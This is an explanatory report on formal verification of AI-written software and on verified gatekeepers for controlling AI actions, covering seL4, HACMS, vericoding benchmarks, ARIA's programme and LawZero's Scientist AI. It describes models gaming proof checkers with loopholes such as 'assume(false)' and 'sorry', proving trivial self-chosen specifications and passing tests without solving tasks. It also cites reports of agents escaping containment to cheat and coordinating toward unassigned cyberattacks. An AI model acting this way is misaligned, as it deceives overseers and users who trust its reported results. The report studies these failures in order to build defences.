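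A list can have any length, so the verifier can't follow the loop one pass at a time. It relies on loop invariants, statements that must be true before the loop starts and after every pass. The second invariant is that m is at least as large as each of the first i numbers. Before the loop, i is 1 and m is the first number, so this is true. If it is true before a pass, it is true afterwards, because the pass sets m to the larger of m and the next number. The loop stops when i equals the length of the list, and the invariant is then the same as the first `ensures` line.

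Dafny passes each of these steps to a solver, which searches for values that would make the step fail. Dafny accepts the function only if the solver proves that no such values exist. It also checks that the loop ends and that the code never reads past the end of the list. The first read, `a[0]`, is safe only because of the precondition.

Without the second invariant, Dafny rejects the function even though the code is still correct, because nothing connects the loop to the postcondition. Finding invariants is a large part of verification work.

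### When the specification is too weak

Suppose the programmer forgets the line `ensures m in a`, and a model writes a version that adds 1 to m at the end. For the list 5, 3, 7, this version returns 8. Dafny accepts it because 8 is at least as large as every number in the list, which is all the specification now requires. A bad precondition can do even more damage. If it required a list of negative length, any code would pass, because no such list exists.

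Experts miss such gaps too. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) gives the example of a Dafny specification that GPT-4 wrote for finding the elements two lists have in common. It required every element of the result to be in both lists, with no duplicates. Expert reviewers labelled it "strong", but a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it. The fix is to require that an element is in the result if and only if it is in both lists.

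Some verified programs have almost no specification. In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) rebuilt a published system that has a model write programs in Dafny, then converts them to Python. They ran it with Claude Opus 4.7 on HumanEval, a standard set of short programming tasks. Dafny accepted 99.1% of the programs, but 94.7% of the accepted ones had no postcondition. For those, Dafny had checked properties such as termination, but not whether the program did its job. Vempaty and colleagues put more blame on the usual practice of reporting a single "verified" percentage than on the system, which never prompted the model for postconditions.

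### seL4, CompCert and the HACMS vehicles

The best-known verified program is seL4, a microkernel, which is the small core of an operating system that controls the hardware and keeps other programs apart. Trustworthy Systems, the Australian group behind seL4, gives its original size as 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly code. The group verified 7,500 lines of the C, leaving out the assembly and the code that starts the machine. The proof took 200,000 lines of Isabelle, and the whole project took about 25 person-years.

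According to *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017), designing and writing the kernel took two person-years, proving it correct took 11, and building the tools for the proof took another nine. The proof alone therefore covered about three lines of C per person-day. One new feature altered less than 5% of the code, but re-verifying the kernel took about a person-year because the change broke many facts that the rest of the proof relied on.

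CompCert, a compiler for the C language, took only three person-years for 42,000 lines of code and proof. Fisher and colleagues suggest two reasons for the difference. A compiler is a series of separate passes, each with its own proof, while the parts of a kernel depend on each other. A compiler's correct behavior can also be described more briefly than a kernel's, because the compiler must simply produce machine code that behaves as the source code does.

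Neither system lost much speed. Programs compiled with CompCert ran 7% slower than with the standard compiler gcc at its first optimisation level and 12% slower than at its second. Passing a message between programs took 227 processor cycles on seL4, against 206 on a comparable unverified kernel.

DARPA's High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems programme (HACMS) tested whether such proofs keep attackers out. At the start, professional hackers had six weeks with each vehicle and its source code, and found serious weaknesses in all of them. They could take over a small quadcopter in flight and crash its operator's computer. Researchers then replaced most of the quadcopter's software. They proved that the new code was memory-safe, meaning it never reads or writes memory it shouldn't, and that it drops every message without valid credentials. The same hackers got another six weeks and could not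 break in.

In the second round, the quadcopter and a full-size Boeing helicopter ran seL4, which separated the critical code from an ordinary Linux system that handled the camera. The hackers received administrator access to the Linux side. In one test, they attacked from there while the quadcopter was flying. They destroyed the camera software but could not get out of their partition or disturb the flight.

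This is good evidence, because the same team had easily broken into the unprotected vehicles. It does not isolate the effect of the proofs, since the researchers also added authentication and redesigned the software. Physical attacks were not allowed, and six weeks is short compared with the time a government or many AI agents could devote to an attack.

Fisher and colleagues concluded that developers should not verify existing code, because writing code and proof together is much easier, and should not try to verify everything. They cite a 2006 estimate that the world had fewer than 5,000 experts in formal methods.

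### Benchmarks for verified code

An AI system can be given this task at three levels of difficulty. At the easiest, it receives a finished program with its specification and supplies only the invariants and other hints for the proof. At the second, it receives only the specification and writes both the program and the proof. At the hardest, it receives a description in English and writes the specification, the program and the proof.

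For the middle task, Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues collected 12,504 specifications in Dafny, Lean and Verus (a verifier for Rust) for *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025). They took existing programs and function descriptions, translated many of them between the three languages, and deleted the code and proofs. A model writes the missing code and proofs, and the verifier checks them. If the check fails, the model receives the error messages and tries again, with up to five attempts on most tasks.

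| Model receives | Model writes | Language | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program and specification | Proof hints | Dafny | 68% in 2024, 96% in 2025 |
| Specification | Program and proof | Dafny | 82% in 2025 |
| Specification | Program and proof | Verus | 44% in 2025 |
| Specification | Program and proof | Lean | 27% in 2025 |
| English description | Specification, program and proof | Rust | 5.5% in 2026 (GPT-5.5) |

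The middle three rows overstate what any single model can do, because they count a task as solved if any of the tested models solved it. According to *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026), the best single model, GPT-5, reached 31% in Verus and 18% in Lean. Lean probably comes last because a model has to write out more of the proof itself, whereas Dafny and Verus leave most steps to an automatic solver. The task sets also differ somewhat between the languages. The figures in all three rows predate September 2025 and surely understate what late-2026 models can do, given that Claude has since written millions of lines of Lean.

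General models do better than specialised ones here, as they increasingly do in mathematics. A 2024 method, dafny-annotator, fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model for the task and supplied working proof hints for 50.6% of programs. *AxDafny* (2026) ran Gemini 3.1 Pro in a loop with the verifier and reached 92.7% on DafnyBench, a set of 782 programs, which is 6.5 points above the best earlier method of its kind. The 96% in the table comes from a different set-up, so models have not necessarily got worse. Specialised training still makes sense for small models that need to be cheap to run. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* picks Dafny for this because its tasks are easier to solve.

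The last row shows results on VeriContest, a 2026 benchmark, as reported by Vempaty and colleagues. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 1.9% with one attempt per problem. Their system, VCG, uses seven cooperating agents, all running the same model. It scored 7.8%, but it had ten attempts per problem and could repair its proofs.

### Verified and ordinary code on similar tasks

The same paper reports that ordinary code generation succeeds 60–90% of the time on problems in the style of LeetCode, a site for practising job interviews. The VeriContest problems are of the same kind, so also requiring a specification and a proof lowers success to about one in 13 (VCG produced 535 fully verified solutions in 6,870 attempts). The drop is largest in this setting, where the model gets no help with the specification.

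*AxDafny* produced verified programs for 52 of 100 competition problems of medium difficulty, but most were too slow to pass the contest's own tests after the system converted them to Python. Six passed, 44 ran out of time, and two ran out of memory. None failed for giving a wrong answer, the kind of error the proofs were meant to rule out. A Dafny postcondition normally doesn't cover running time, and a slow, simple algorithm is easier to prove correct than a fast, clever one. Part of the slowness may be due to Python.

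Verified code can be fast. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) reports that Con-leche, a checker for Lean proofs, executes about 31% fewer instructions than Lean's official checker on the whole of Mathlib. Claude wrote Con-leche and proved it consistent under heavy expert supervision. Fisher and colleagues argued in 2017 that verified programs tend to be slower because each shortcut needs its own proof, and people stop adding shortcuts once the program is fast enough. If models write the proofs, people have less reason to stop adding shortcuts at that point.

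### Proofs for software people already use

By late 2026, AI had also produced proofs about existing programs, which HACMS had advised against attempting. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the startup Theorem in which Claude proved security properties for 123 open-source libraries. All of them belong to OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that tests software by fuzzing (running it on huge numbers of random inputs and watching for crashes).

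Claude turned each fuzz test, which checks that a program doesn't crash on the inputs tried, into a theorem that it doesn't crash on any input under 64 megabytes. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the work took a few weeks and covered 239 entry points, the places where a fuzz test feeds data into a library. Rocq, the proof assistant formerly called Coq, checked the proofs. They are about the compiled machine code, so a compiler bug can't invalidate them.

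The Russian technology site OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports a total of about 180 million lines of proof, roughly 900 times as many as in the original seL4 proof. The average program had 18,000 machine instructions and needed 600,000 lines of proof. During the work, Claude found and fixed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including a buffer overflow in libexpat, a widely used library for reading XML files.

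But the theorem is much weaker than seL4's. A library that returned the wrong contents of a file without crashing would still satisfy it. The proofs also assume a single-threaded program on a RISC-V processor, with a model of Linux and a fixed amount of memory. Most servers and laptops have other processors, which run different compiled code. The security firm Zellic is working on proofs for one such type, x86. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, presents what he believes is the first published proof to cover everything a Linux process does when it runs a 64-bit x86 program, including the standard C library. The firm used frontier models guided by human experts.

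Two smaller results from Anthropic's project have stronger specifications. Claude proved that the Linux kernel's version of zlib, a compression format, follows the published standard. It also wrote a Rust interpreter for part of the Python language, with a Verus proof that it follows a formal description of how Python behaves.

So AI has reversed the first lesson from HACMS, at least for simple properties. There is still no comparable result for the full correctness of large existing programs.

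### Why specifications get cheaper more slowly

The seL4 team needed about four person-months to write the kernel's main specification and 11 person-years to complete the proof, so the specification's share of the effort drew little concern. If AI reduced the proof effort a hundredfold and changed nothing else, the proof would take 1.3 person-months and the specification would account for three-quarters of the combined effort.

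Models can also write specifications quickly, but it is hard to check whether those specifications are right. If a model generates a thousand candidate proofs, the verifier will reject every bad one without human help. No program can do this for specifications because, as Lahiri puts it, there is no oracle for their correctness "other than the user". In his example, a request to remove duplicates from the list 1, 2, 3, 2, 4 could mean keeping one copy of each number, which gives 1, 2, 3, 4, or removing every number that repeats, which gives 1, 3, 4. A model can write a correct specification and proof for either reading, but only the user can say which one they wanted.

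People therefore have to read specifications, and they read no faster than before. When both are written in the same notation, the seL4 specification is about a third as long as the C code. It is also simpler, so reading it takes less work, but this saving is much smaller than the saving in proofs. Specifications also need maintenance. If a company changes its software's requirements every week, somebody has to check every week whether the new specification expresses the change.

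Tolmach and Klaus (2026) make this argument in *The proof is in the spec*, drawing on experience at a company that sells verification. They discuss an exercise in which Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code at Anthropic, had Claude Opus 5.5 describe one of the company's software packages in Lean and got 16 bug fixes from a couple of short prompts. They accept that the bugs were real and the method useful, but the model also wrote the formal description and chose the properties, so the exercise couldn't establish that the package was correct. A verification company has an interest in saying that expertise still matters, but the results of Vempaty and colleagues support the same argument. Every program that VCG delivers has a proof linked to a written specification, yet 11.5% of them failed hidden tests on one benchmark and 14.8% on another. If the tests and tools were sound, the specifications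 in those cases did not capture the task.

The difficulty of writing a specification varies a great deal with the kind of software. "Never crashes" is the same for every program, so nobody has to write it anew. In 2017, Facebook's Infer was already checking properties of this general sort automatically on millions of lines of code. A compiler, a data format with a published standard, or a faster version of an existing function is nearly as easy to specify, because the source language, the standard or the old function defines correct behavior. A payroll system or a user interface is harder to specify because it has no such reference.

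### Bugs that lie outside the proof

A specification describes the program's surroundings as well as its task, and that part of the description can be wrong too. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) reports 16 bugs, found through review and testing, in three systems that spread work over many computers and came with machine-checked proofs. Some of the bugs crashed servers or returned wrong results to users. None was in the protocols that the proofs covered. The bugs came from false assumptions, mostly at the points where verified code met unverified code, such as the routines that send data over a network or write it to disk.

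Tests of CompCert gave a similar result. In 2011 John Regehr reported that his team had found 325 bugs in C compilers by feeding them random programs. A few were in CompCert, but only in a front end that nobody had verified and in its model of the hardware. In six years of processor time, the team found no case in which the verified part produced wrong code, and CompCert was the only compiler in the study for which this was true.

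*Who watches the watchers* (kirancodes.me) describes recent fuzzing of a verified version of zlib written in Lean. The fuzzing exposed a buffer overflow in the Lean runtime, the unverified software that runs compiled Lean programs.

These studies are more favourable to verification than they may seem. Each found that the verified part was as good as promised and that the errors were in a much smaller body of assumptions, where people can concentrate their testing. Fonseca and colleagues built a testing tool that could automatically detect 13 of the 16 bugs they had found. Proving things about compiled code, as Anthropic and Zellic do, removes some of the assumptions. But an attacker needs only one mistake, even if it is outside the proof.

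### Letting models draft and test specifications

The best answer to the problem of specifications is that people can get help writing them. A model can draft a specification, and a program can test the draft before anyone attempts a proof.

Lahiri describes two such tests, which need only some examples of correct input and output. A specification is sound on those examples if it accepts every correct output, and complete to the extent that it rejects deliberately altered outputs. For the shared elements of 1, 2, 3 and 2, 3, 4, the correct output is 2, 3. The GPT-4 specification accepts this output, so it passes the first test. It also accepts an altered output, the empty list, so it fails the second. Lahiri applied these measures to a set of specifications that experts had already labelled, and found three wrong labels and two inconsistent specifications that people had overlooked.

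Researchers also had language models write postconditions for large Java projects and checked them against hundreds of real, known bugs. The postconditions caught only one in eight, but this was useful in 2024 because some of those bugs had escaped an established tool. GPT-4's postconditions were much better than GPT-3.5's, so current models would probably catch more.

Other systems ask the user what the program should do, but in a form easier to understand than formal logic. TiCoder generates several versions of a program, finds an input on which they disagree, and asks which output is right. For example, if the program should return the elements shared by [1, 2, 2] and [2, 2, 3], the user can say whether [2, 2] is acceptable without reading any code. In a study with 15 professional developers, the share of AI-written code that they judged correctly rose from 40% to 84%. The study was small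 and used short tasks, and the method resolves an ambiguity only when the generated versions handle it differently.

Software can be tested much more extensively when a trusted program already exists to compare it with. To test the verified Python interpreter, Anthropic's project ran more than 1.7 million random programs on both the interpreter and CPython, the standard version. According to OpenNET, the results matched in 99.95% of cases, and the differences, fewer than a thousand, were known edge cases. Since the interpreter provably follows its formal description, the comparison in effect tested the description.

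All this makes specifications easier to write, and they will get easier still as models improve. But the tests bring back some of the uncertainty that proof was meant to remove. Although the proof covers every input, the evidence that it proves the right thing comes from a limited number of examples.

### Proof checkers as a training signal

Verification takes extra work, but it could also make models better. Models learn to program by reinforcement learning, which rewards programs that pass tests, so a model can learn to pass the tests without solving the problem. A version of `Max` that always returns 7 passes a test on the list 5, 3, 7, but it can't be proved to meet the specification, so it would earn no reward if a proof were required. The verifier also reports which condition failed, giving the model more information than a failed test does.

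Because of this difference, Bursuc and colleagues let the models see the formal specifications and the verifier's errors but not the unit tests. A model that saw the tests could easily write code just to pass them.

The most direct evidence that the signal from verification helps comes from Auto-Verus, a system Lahiri discusses. It had a model write specifications and proofs for Rust programs, discarded those that failed the verifier or the tests for soundness and completeness, and trained the model on the rest. After several rounds, the model's proof accuracy was 3.6 times that of GPT-4o prompted without examples. AlphaProof learned in much the same way. However, both results concern skill at proving, and GPT-4o is now an old, weak baseline. Neither result establishes that practice with proofs makes a model better at ordinary programming, the improvement that would offset the added work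 of assurance.

Models also use loopholes to pass proof checkers without a valid proof. Verus accepts any code after the line `assume(false)`, because everything follows from a false assumption, and Lean lets `sorry` stand in for a missing proof. Bursuc and colleagues had to add a separate check for such tricks, including some they discovered only when models used them during the experiments. Such cheating is fairly easy to stop, because a language has a limited number of loopholes and a program can search for them.

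Bugs in the checker itself, like the one that let through a bogus proof of Fermat's theorem, are more worrying. De Moura, who created Lean, writes that AI agents are very effective at finding weaknesses in its kernel. Xena considers it too simple to conclude that this makes a Lean check nearly worthless. Lean now comes with four additional checkers. A training run can use several, as the Lean and Mathlib communities did for the Riemann proof, but it must then check each proof several times.

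A model that chooses its own specification can pass verification much more easily by proving something trivial. Before VCG's release, about 27% of its components that had passed Dafny did not refer to the specification they were supposed to meet. Some may have had sensible postconditions of their own, but Vempaty and colleagues describe one whose postcondition required only a result of at least zero, and whose code returned 0. Nobody had trained the model to do this, but training with a reward that depended only on Dafny's acceptance would make it more common.

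The signal is therefore hard to game only when someone else has fixed the specification, and few such specifications exist to train on. Before the vericoding benchmark, the largest collections for verifying programs in these languages had fewer than 1,000 examples, while one mathematical collection had 183,000 theorems. Even in the new benchmark, Bursuc and colleagues inspected a random sample of translated specifications and found a handful that a trivial program could satisfy.

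## AI that acts only through a verified gatekeeper

An AI system that runs part of a power grid or orders medicines affects the world outside the computer, so proofs about software are not enough. Proofs about its actions also need a mathematical description of that world. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) sets out a framework for such proofs. The AI can propose any action, but the action is carried out only if a separate program, often called a gatekeeper, can establish that it is safe enough.

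### One action on a power grid

The framework has three parts. The world model describes how each of the AI's possible outputs would affect its surroundings. The safety specification states which effects are acceptable. The verifier must prove that, if the world model is right, a proposed output meets the specification, or at least calculate an upper limit on the probability that it doesn't.

Suppose a district gets its electricity from a local gas plant running at 300 megawatts (MW) and two transmission lines that can each carry 400 MW. An AI system proposes turning the plant down to 200 MW for the next hour because power from the lines is cheaper.

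According to the world model, demand during that hour will be between 500 and 580 MW. The model gives no probabilities within this range, so a proof has to work for every value in it. Each line fails with a probability of at most 1 in 10,000, and both fail in the same hour with a probability of at most 1 in a million. The second bound is a hundred times what independent failures would give, because one storm can bring down both lines. The specification requires that the chance of a shortage during the hour not exceed 1 in 100,000.

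The verifier takes the highest possible demand and goes through the cases:

| Lines working | Supply with the plant at 200 MW | Enough for 580 MW? | Probability, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 1,000 MW | Yes | – |
| One | 600 MW | Yes | 1 in 5,000 |
| None | 200 MW | No | 1 in a million |

Only the last case causes a shortage, so the gatekeeper allows the change. *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann's 2026 plan for a British research programme, suggests limiting the extra risk compared with doing nothing. The change passes that test too, because even 300 MW from the plant would not meet the lowest demand if both lines failed. But more homes would lose power with the plant at 200 MW, and a specification that checks only whether there is a shortage does not measure this.

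If the AI had proposed 100 MW, the failure of a single line could cause a shortage. The upper bound on the probability of a shortage would rise to 1 in 5,000, 20 times the allowed maximum, and the gatekeeper would block the change. As with a car, the backup system has to be safe too, so Dalrymple and colleagues require a trustworthy one. Here it could be a simple rule that keeps the plant at 300 MW.

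They also recommend comparing incoming measurements with the world model while the system runs. If demand reached 590 MW, the backup would take over, because the last proof assumed that demand could not get that high. Approval can also expire after a fixed period, at which point the AI hands over to the backup unless the verifier has approved its next plan. Shorter periods make the proofs easier.

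### How much the guarantee depends on the model

Dalrymple and colleagues grade each part by how much safety it would provide if it worked:

| Part | Lowest level | An intermediate level | Highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model | 0: none | 3: cause-and-effect models that experts have fully audited | 5: none needed, because the specification holds in every possible world |
| Specification | 0: none | 3: hand-written rules for limited properties | 7: everything that people might want, in every context |
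| Verifier | 0: no quantitative guarantee | 6: estimates that become exact with unlimited computation | 10: a sound limit on the probability of failure, with a proof that people can read |

The grid example would be at level 3 for the first two parts and at least level 9 for the verifier. Dalrymple and colleagues think strong guarantees need a verifier at level 8 or above. A standard set of tests is only level 2.

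No verifier can make up for a wrong world model. Suppose the model is wrong with a probability of at most ε at each step. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that a system proven to meet its specification for n steps of the model will then meet it in reality with a probability of at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ.

If ε is 1 in 10,000 per hour, this is 99.8% for a day but only 42% for a year. The real system may do much better, since a wrong model does not always lead to harm, but the proof can't show that. In the grid example, the same ε would raise the upper bound on the risk from 1 in a million to about 1 in 10,000, ten times what the specification allows. The engineers would then need a better-tested model, and a better proof would not help.

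### The claim that such systems could compete

Dalrymple and colleagues argue that AI systems with guarantees could plausibly remain competitive with those without them. Their main reason is that companies have to repeat safety tests for every new model, but can reuse a specification and a method of verification with much less extra work. They also expect AI to do much of the proving and to help people write specifications.

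This argument is about the future and has no measurements behind it. Its eight examples are sketches of possible systems, and some of the world models they need are far harder to build than others. Translating a program from C to Rust requires a description of the allowed inputs and of what an attacker can do, while medical diagnosis requires a model of the human body.

The cost argument seems sound for a power grid, because transmission lines do not change whenever a company releases a new AI model. It is weaker for a general assistant that gets new kinds of task every day. Performance also suffers whenever the verifier rejects a safe action. If demand in the example never exceeded 500 MW, the plant could have run at 100 MW without extra danger from a single line failure, so the district would have paid for fuel it didn't need.

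### ARIA's change of course

The closest thing to a direct test of the framework is a £59 million programme at ARIA, the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency. Dalrymple was the programme's director when it began in 2024. ARIA wanted to show that frontier AI could do valuable work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees, and hoped this would build agreement that powerful AI should be deployed only through gatekeepers.

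The programme had three parts: tools for writing world models and checking proofs, specialised machine learning to produce AI that could use those tools, and applications. For the second part, ARIA's *TA2 Phase 2 programme solicitation call* (2025) offered one organisation an £18 million grant, with a deadline of 1 October 2025.

ARIA stopped the selection before choosing anyone and moved the £18 million to the tools. In ARIA's interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (28 November 2025), Dalrymple says that every frontier model of the previous 12 months had been more capable than he expected. He had come to think that ARIA would probably select nobody, because general models would soon have many of the necessary abilities "by default".

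ARIA also dropped a planned call for applications in physical systems. According to the programme's web page, *Safeguarded AI*, these were meant to demonstrate a much less risky way to deploy AI than a general-purpose chatbot. ARIA had planned the call on the assumption that the most dangerous general models might not become openly available, which it now considers false. A verified gatekeeper protects people less if anyone can get a comparable model without one.

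Ammann, who has since replaced Dalrymple as director, set out the new direction in May 2026. She thinks international agreement on gatekeepers is now less likely to come in time. The programme therefore aims to make society harder to attack, starting with cybersecurity. One of Dalrymple's early ideas was a verified firewall for power grids, water systems and air traffic control, which once communicated over dedicated wires and now often use the internet.

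The tools are still ambitious. Ammann describes a common language for models that combine software, physical processes, chance and neural networks, and a database that accepts a theorem only with a valid proof. People would review the specifications and assumptions, and large groups of AI agents would do most of the proving. For physical systems too complicated for ordinary proofs, the agents would train neural certificates like those for small controllers.

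There are few results so far. In SoTA Letters' *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*, Ammann announced £20 million for cybersecurity projects. Teams work in eight-week cycles, and in each cycle an independent red team attacks what they have built. ARIA has chosen eight projects, whose targets range from software for containing AI agents to code on millions of Android devices. Its programme page describes the projects' aims but gives no results from the attacks. A second round offers £2.5–3.5 million per team, and Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* gives 30 November 2026 as the date for notifying applicants.

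Evidence from physical systems is even thinner. One team has interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of the processes involved. It is now working with companies to build and test AI systems. This is useful preparation, but it is too early to compare those systems with unguarded AI. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

### Whether the architecture lost

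ARIA had planned to pay for AI tailored to its tools, but dropped the plan because it forecast that general models would be able to do the work sooner. This resembles the pattern Sutton describes and could be read as a defeat for the specialised architecture, although the two approaches were never compared. The forecast has held up well. Within a year of the decision, Claude had written a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, although nobody had built it specially for Lean.

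The other reading is that the checker gained a better source of proposals and proofs. ARIA cancelled the part of the programme that would produce them and spent the money on the part that checks them. Like Lean, a gatekeeper becomes more useful as the models that generate its inputs improve. Ammann has also argued that the bitter lesson counts against hand-coded heuristics but not against AI for formal proof, which relies on learning and search, the two methods Sutton favours.

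For proofs, the evidence fits the second reading better. But neither reading settles whether a gatekeeper can compete when it needs a model of the physical world. ARIA turned to cybersecurity, where much of the world model describes how programs and processors behave. The programme may now repeat the success of HACMS on a much larger scale and still leave the original question about grids and medicine mostly open.

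### Can anyone model the world well enough?

In a detailed 2024 critique of the framework, Andrew Dickson objects that proofs apply only to systems of symbols. One of his examples is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers used formal methods to check its landing software, but they proved nothing about the landing. Dickson cites an analysis that attributes about 20% of the risk of failure in Mars missions to software, so a perfect proof about the code would not reduce the other 80%.

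He thinks the most serious dangers from AI are much harder to model, and that proving a new virus harmless would require simulating a human body for years. In 2022, simulating one very simple cell for 20 minutes was close to the limit. A simulator would also need data about the body's starting state, and mapping about a millionth of one human brain produced 1.4 petabytes.

Ammann, who also co-wrote the framework's paper, replied that a model can be useful without being exact, as long as it is sound, meaning that everything it states is true. For example, "Demand will be between 500 and 580 MW" can be true without giving the exact demand. For a virus, she suggests asking only whether its proteins could get it into a human cell, by checking each against the proteins on the surface of human cells instead of simulating a body. The test would wrongly reject some helpful gene therapies, and she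 accepts that it is too hard for now.

Steve Omohundro, another co-author, proposes an easier solution for DNA synthesis machines. A biosafety board approves a list of safe sequences, and the machine provably refuses to make anything else. This would work, but only because the proof doesn't have to cover any biology. The board still has to judge by ordinary means which sequences are safe, and anyone with a new sequence has to wait for its decision.

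Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who attended the workshop where work on the framework's paper began, doubts that people can build models that are both sound and precise enough to be useful. In the grid example, a model that allowed for any demand between 0 and 1,000 MW would almost certainly be sound. But under that model, losing one line could cause a shortage even with the plant at 300 MW, so the verifier would reject every option as too risky, including doing nothing.

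Omohundro answers that engineers already deal with a complicated world by designing systems whose behaviour they can predict. Dalrymple and colleagues make a similar point about bridges. About a quarter of those built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and better theory later brought failures below 0.4% per decade. This record is good evidence for modelling and safety margins but weaker for formal proof, since builders made most of that progress with ordinary calculations.

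Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that an AI can be very dangerous only if it can carry out complicated plans reliably, and that this would require a predictable world. If so, accurate world models must be possible. But the AI's own model might be a neural network that nobody can audit. An attacker also needs only one plan that works, whereas a verifier has to rule out every harmful outcome.

Their reply that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world is stronger. In a world model, the assumptions are at least written down, so other people can look for mistakes. That is an advantage over a test with unstated assumptions, even if the model is too rough to support a strong guarantee.

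Dickson's remaining doubt was whether AI would help soon enough. He accepted that it would get better at proving theorems, but saw little sign that it could transform modelling and specification before superintelligence arrived. Omohundro expected AI to reach the level of a mathematics PhD by 2026, and it has gone well beyond that. Dickson's distinction between proof and specification still looks right, because specifications have become easier to produce much more slowly than proofs have. In her 2026 letter in SoTA Letters, Ammann writes that getting the specification and assumptions right for a real system "remains genuinely hard".

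### Are there useful specifications?

Hatfield-Dodds also doubts that people can specify and verify nontrivial safety properties. He complains that advocates defend the framework's feasibility by talking about closed, well-understood fields, but explain its importance by talking about powerful AI in general. In a talk on formal verification, he said that the weights of large models are intractable to reason about.

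Ammann and Omohundro largely agree about the weights, which a gatekeeper doesn't need to verify. Ammann answers that a specification can list the states one particular system must avoid, as the shortage rule does for the grid, and doesn't have to capture human values.

A version of the simplex architecture, which some researchers propose for cars, can simplify the specification further. The verifier only has to show that the AI will leave the system in a state from which the backup can recover. According to Ammann, looking two steps ahead may be enough. On the grid, this would mean proving that the gas plant could return to 300 MW in time to prevent a shortage. The engineers would still have to verify the backup, but it can be much simpler than the AI.

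Hatfield-Dodds likes the plan to monitor systems while they run, but thinks monitoring would be pointless if there were a real guarantee. This is partly unfair, because the guarantee depends on the world model, so it makes sense to watch for signs that the model is wrong. But he has a point about the name "guaranteed safe", which overstates what a proof about a model can show.

Dickson raises a related problem with machines that other people own, since a valid proof may describe a different machine from the one in the room. Ammann proposes using cryptography to tie the proof to a particular system, along with tamper-resistant hardware. Someone then has to establish that the hardware works, which Dickson thinks would require continuous physical inspections.

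Ammann recommends the framework for fields such as electricity grids and supply chains. She does not think it suits problems that depend on what individual people will do, or chatbots, because natural language is too open. She argues that it could still matter more widely, because many narrow gatekeepers could protect infrastructure from dangerous AI systems elsewhere. That seems reasonable, but it is a more modest claim than guaranteeing the safety of general AI. Hatfield-Dodds has asked for a demonstration, and ARIA's eight projects could provide one for software.

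### Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning and another co-author of the framework's paper, is pursuing a version in which an AI learns the world model. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* reports that he launched the organisation LawZero in Montreal in June 2025 with $40 million from philanthropists. LawZero's planned system, Scientist AI, would have no goals of its own and would not act in the world. It would estimate how likely another AI's proposed action is to cause harm, and block the action if the risk is too high.

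The need for a guard of this kind has become more obvious. Bengio's *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* describes recent incidents in which AI agents escaped their containment to cheat on tasks and coordinated towards goals nobody had given them, such as launching cyberattacks.

The method that Bengio proposed in 2024 considers many theories of how the world works, instead of relying on one. If D is the available data and T is a theory, the system estimates P(T | D), the probability of the theory given the data. The risk of an action is then

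P(harm | action, D) = Σ P(harm | action, T) · P(T | D),

where the sum runs over all the theories. Suppose there are three:

| Theory | Probability given the data | Probability of harm if the theory is true |
|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 0.01% |
| B | 9% | 0.1% |
| C | 1% | 20% |

The average risk is about 0.22%, so the action would pass if the limit were 1%. A more cautious guard would use the risk predicted by the worst theory that is still plausible. If theory C counts as plausible, that risk is 20% and the guard blocks the action. This protects against too much confidence in a wrong theory, but a guard that counts too many unlikely theories as plausible will block a lot of harmless work.

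Nobody can do this calculation exactly for the real world. Bengio's approach trains a neural network to approximate it, and the results should get closer to the right probabilities as the network gets larger and trains for longer. Dalrymple and colleagues place this kind of convergence at only level 6 on their scale for verifiers, because it doesn't establish how large the error is at any given time. They suggest estimating the error by sampling. Even perfect probabilities would help little if the network didn't consider the true theory.

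Scientist AI would guarantee less than a gatekeeper that checks proofs, because a large network produces its judgement without a certificate that a small separate program could check. In this respect, it is more like Waymo's AI-based checking layer than Lean's kernel. But it might be able to judge actions for which nobody has written a world model.

Digital Journal's *Yoshua Bengio's answer to AI you can't govern is another AI* (2026) reports that LawZero has made a formal safety case for Scientist AI, a system that watches, judges and blocks the models companies already run. A safety case is a structured argument that a system will be safe if certain assumptions hold. It cannot by itself establish that Scientist AI would be a better guard than an ordinary frontier model told to look for harmful actions. A direct test would give both the same proposed actions and the same amount of computation,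 then count the harmful actions each missed and the harmless ones each blocked.

### What a gatekeeper could cover today

A gatekeeper works best where the AI acts through a narrow channel with an exact format. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest starting with such cases, including computers with a proof that nobody can log in without the right credentials, and AI chips that work only in a certain place or for a limited time.

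| Proposed action | What a proof could cover now | What has no usable model |
|---|---|---|
| Install new code in a firewall | The code doesn't crash and drops messages without valid credentials | Attacks outside the stated assumptions, such as tampering with the hardware |
| Send data out of an AI agent's container | The data goes only to approved addresses | What the recipient does with it |
| Make a DNA sequence | The sequence is on an approved list | Whether a new sequence could harm people |
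| Change a power plant's output | The grid stays within its limits for the stated demand and failures | Failures and attacks that nobody included |
| Follow another car | The gap stays safe if the sensors are right | Whether the cameras have missed something |
| Give medical advice | Doses stay within fixed limits | How this patient will respond |
| Write to a customer | The message uses an approved template | Whether a freely written message will mislead the customer |

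The entries for code are based on proofs that researchers have completed for real programs. The grid entry is less certain because engineers would first have to agree on the demand range and the failure probabilities, and test both against years of records.

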